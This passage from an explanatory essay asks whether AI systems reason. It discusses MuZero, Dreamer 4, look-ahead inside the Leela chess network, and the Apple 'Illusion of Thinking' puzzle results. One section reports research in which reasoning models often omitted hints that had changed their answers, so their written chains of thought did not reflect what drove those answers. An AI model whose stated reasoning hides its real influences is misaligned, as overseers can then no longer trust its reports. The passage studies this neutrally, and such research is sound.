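Gershman and Goodman's subjects were still reasoning, since they combined a remembered result with a new step. A system that produces the whole answer in one step is less clearly reasoning. The gravitational-wave network makes inferences in the statistical sense, and it might also count as reasoning under a standard like Buckner's if its estimates guided what it did next. It does not reason under Nwadike and colleagues' definition, but the case for the complete procedure is slightly stronger because it also tests the network's estimates against the data.

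### Running the model forward

Systems that learn to act differ in a similar way. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) suggests that learning habitual responses is like amortised inference, while using a model to work out each choice is like doing the full calculation.

Google DeepMind's MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues described in 2019, works through steps to choose its moves. It learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. For each move, it turns the current position into an internal state, uses a learned function to predict the state that would follow each candidate move, and continues from the most promising ones. It does this search without being given the rules. At Go, its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, rose by more than 1,000 points when the same network had 50 seconds per move instead of a tenth of a second,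 so the improvement came from running the model for longer.

Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) tries out actions in its model only during training. It learned from recorded play to predict what happens in the video game Minecraft, then practised inside its own predictions until it could obtain diamonds, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. When it acts in the real game, it responds directly to what it sees, without first trying out alternatives in its model. It is an amortised planner, and whether we say it reasons about Minecraft may depend on whether we count its training.

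In a 2022 paper, the computer scientist Yann LeCun described reasoning as planning at the time of choice, in which an agent uses a world model to predict the results of possible actions and picks those that best meet its objectives. He also allowed that an agent can practise a planned response until it becomes automatic. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that his company, AMI Labs, aims to build world models that predict an abstract summary of what happens next and leave out details like individual pixels or words.

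LeCun agrees with Nwadike and colleagues that reasoning is a process, but he puts a world model at the centre of it. His account fits practical questions, such as how to get a sofa through a door, better than it fits the derivation of MUI. It also sets a high standard for a world model. Millière and Buckner note that, on one demanding view, a system must be able to run its model "offline" to simulate possible futures. They also note that there is no evidence that Othello-GPT uses its board this way.

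### Look-ahead inside a chess network

A network that answers in one pass might still do some planning between its first layer and its last. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looks for such planning in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. Leela normally combines a network with an external search like MuZero's, but the paper studies only the network, which takes one position as input and outputs a probability for each legal move.

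The study used about 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. A player who doesn't see the rook move has little reason to give up the knight. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, which made this possible to test in several ways:

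- The researchers made a small change to the board that altered the best move, and transplanted activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. In the tenth layer, disturbing the square of the *third* move, such as h4, had an average effect large enough to reduce the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. Apart from the squares directly involved in the first move or the change to the board, no other square mattered nearly as much.
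- One attention head often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's. The researchers blocked this single connection, out of about 1.5 million, and in more than a tenth of the puzzles the effect was at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%.
- A simple probe could read the square of the third move from the activations with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe managed 15% on a network with random weights.

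Together these results are good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. Jenner and colleagues picked puzzles that favour look-ahead, followed only one line of play, and can't say exactly how the network looks ahead. They therefore claim look-ahead but not search, which would involve comparing several lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found evidence that the network considers alternatives and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks varies a good deal with the position.

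Leela's network works through a short sequence of future moves in its layers, and the result affects its choice. This counts against the view that a single pass can only be a reflex. But the network always has 15 layers and can't use more for a hard position, so it fails the requirement that stopping depend on intermediate results. Leela's external search can continue for as long as the clock allows.

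The network also doesn't always play the move it finds by looking ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move the network would choose after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer had the right move but the final layer replaced it, usually with a quieter one. Look-ahead still worked normally in these positions, and the part of the network that estimates who is winning favored the right move in 97% of them. When the researchers adjusted the activations to weaken the later layers' bias toward safe play, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

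A person can also calculate that a sacrifice wins and then lose their nerve, and we wouldn't deny that they had reasoned. But someone who tested the network only by its moves would conclude that it had missed the checkmate. To find out whether a system works through steps, we therefore have to ask separately whether the steps occur and whether they determine the answer.

### Whether the written steps do the work

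Many current language models write a chain of thought before they answer. This text could remove the limits of a single pass, and it often reads like someone working through a problem. When a person does long multiplication on paper, each line is an input to the next, so a wrong digit early on usually makes the answer wrong. We can't assume that a model's answer depends on its written steps in the same way.

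Kambhampati and colleagues argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) that we shouldn't call a model's intermediate text reasoning. Part of their evidence comes from an experiment by Stechly and colleagues, who trained small transformers to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, the steps a standard search algorithm takes to solve it, and the solution. The models often wrote invalid steps and then gave a correct path. The researchers also trained models on examples in which the steps came from a different maze. These models did about as well as the others, and sometimes better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

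A record of a different maze doesn't show which way to turn in this one, so something other than the meaning of the steps must have helped, perhaps the extra computation a model does while it writes. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) found that suitably trained transformers can solve some problems with the help of meaningless dots. Dots let the model do more work in parallel, but they can't record where the ball is after each swap and don't remove the limit on consecutive steps.

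The maze experiment therefore shows that a model can benefit from writing text that doesn't describe how it reaches its answer. It doesn't show that models always do, and these were small models trained for one task. Nwadike and colleagues suggest testing separately whether a chain of thought is *valid*, meaning that its steps are correct, and whether it is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects the information the model relied on. A valid proof is not faithful if the model wrote it to justify an answer it already had. A chain can also be faithful but invalid, for example when it contains an arithmetic mistake that leads the model to the wrong answer.

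A researcher can test faithfulness by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes to match. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 by cutting chains of thought short and inserting mistakes. The answers depended heavily on the written steps for some tasks and hardly at all for others. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues put hints to the answer in their questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. People also leave out influences on their choices, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did.

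A model can omit a hint and still need the rest of its text to reach the answer, so these failures don't show that the text has no effect. The text is more likely to matter when a problem is too long to solve in one pass. If a model can give the answer immediately, changing its chain of thought may change nothing. But if a model tracks a ball through hundreds of swaps, and can't do this without writing, the text must contain the running record. Changing "the ball is under cup 3" to "cup 4" should then change the answer in a way that we can calculate in advance. This would be fairly strong evidence that the written steps are part of the model's reasoning, as they are when a person works through a problem on paper.

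### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known attack on written reasoning is *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested models on puzzles that they could make gradually harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. On the easiest puzzles, models that wrote a chain of thought did no better than models that didn't. They did better on harder puzzles, but both kinds of model got almost nothing right on the hardest.

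Shojaee and colleagues also found that models wrote less as they approached this collapse, although they had room to write more. Giving them a procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped, which would be surprising if they had been following the procedure.

Within days, Alex Lawsen replied in a short paper, written with the help of Claude, that some puzzles required more text than the models could produce and others had no solution. The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with n discs has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 discs take 32,767. Even at a few tokens per move, this is more than the 64,000 tokens available to some of the models. In the river-crossing puzzle, the researchers had marked the models wrong for failing to get six or more pairs of people across in a boat that held three, which is impossible under the rules. Lawsen also reported that models could write a short program to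 solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs.

Both objections are correct, but they don't explain all the results. Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi had already collapsed at about ten discs, where the solution takes 1,023 moves and fits easily within the limit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed at a river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) later removed the impossible crossings and found that models could solve some with more than 100 pairs, but still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs.

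The collapse is also less mysterious than it looks. Suppose that a model makes each move correctly with a fixed probability and that one wrong move spoils the solution:

| Discs | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 10 | 1,023 | Under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 15 | 32,767 | About 0 | About 0 | 4% |

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will solve far fewer puzzles with ten discs than with seven, even though it is equally good at every move. Most people who know the method would probably also make a mistake somewhere in the 1,023 moves that ten discs require if they had no pegs to look at. A sudden drop in accuracy is therefore not by itself a sign that the earlier successes were fake, though occasional mistakes don't explain why the models wrote less on harder puzzles or why they failed at 11 moves.

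Meyerson and colleagues later showed how much depends on the way the steps are arranged. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), they had a language model solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each run received the current position and a strategy, and chose one move. The researchers ran the model several times per move and took a vote. The system made no mistakes, but the surrounding program kept track of the position and decided when to stop. By Nwadike and colleagues' definition, the model and the program did the search together.

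More recent models have made it hard to maintain that written reasoning always fails on problems long enough to be interesting. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts the Apple paper with later gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and with a famous open problem that a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved at the first attempt in May 2026. Mathematicians can check every line of a finished proof, but the proof may differ from the text the model wrote while working toward it. To find out whether that text produced the proof, someone would have to alter a step in the text and see whether the model then wrote a different proof, or none.
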